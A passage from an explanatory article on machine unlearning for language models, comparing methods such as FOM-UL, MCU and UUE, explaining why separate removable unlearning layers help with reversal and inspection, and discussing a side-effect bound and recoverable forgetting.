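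The paper also reports that FOM-UL moved 5.6 percent of the updated weights by at least half a four-bit step, compared with 0.7 percent for gradient ascent on the whole model. However, the same table gives the median change under FOM-UL as 1.18 times half a step. If that were right, more than half of the updated weights would have moved by at least half a step, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The paper does not claim that FOM-UL guarantees erasure.

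### Why a company might want a removable layer

Being able to restore the original model is useful if, for example, a deletion request turns out to be fraudulent or a rights holder later grants a licence. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as an ordinary user and sends a burst of deletion requests to ruin the model. With a separate layer for each request, a company could remove the attacker's layers and keep the rest. If it had changed the model's own weights, it would need a saved copy from before the attack and would have to repeat any genuine deletions made since. Tests of MCU showed that reversing a single request is less reliable once layers overlap.

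A separate layer also lets a developer inspect the change. The developer can run the same prompts with and without it, so any difference in the answers comes from the deletion. For UUE, Wang and colleagues can also calculate a limit on the side effects. Let E be the change to the adapter's matrix, and let H contain the vectors of the retained texts as columns. UUE's restriction on the directions of change guarantees that

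‖EH‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and γ is a threshold that the developer sets. With γ = 0.01, the value used in the TOFU tests, the total change to the retained vectors is at most a tenth of the size of E. The limit covers only the texts in the developer's sample.

Unlearning can be reversible even if the base model doesn't keep the deleted knowledge. *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (2022), a paper from outside language modelling, moves the knowledge out of the original network into a separate "deposit module". If the owner resolves the rights dispute, it can use the module to restore the knowledge. If it loses, it could delete the module and keep using the network. A company using an unlearning layer can't delete the knowledge this way, because the knowledge is still in the base model, which the company has to keep.
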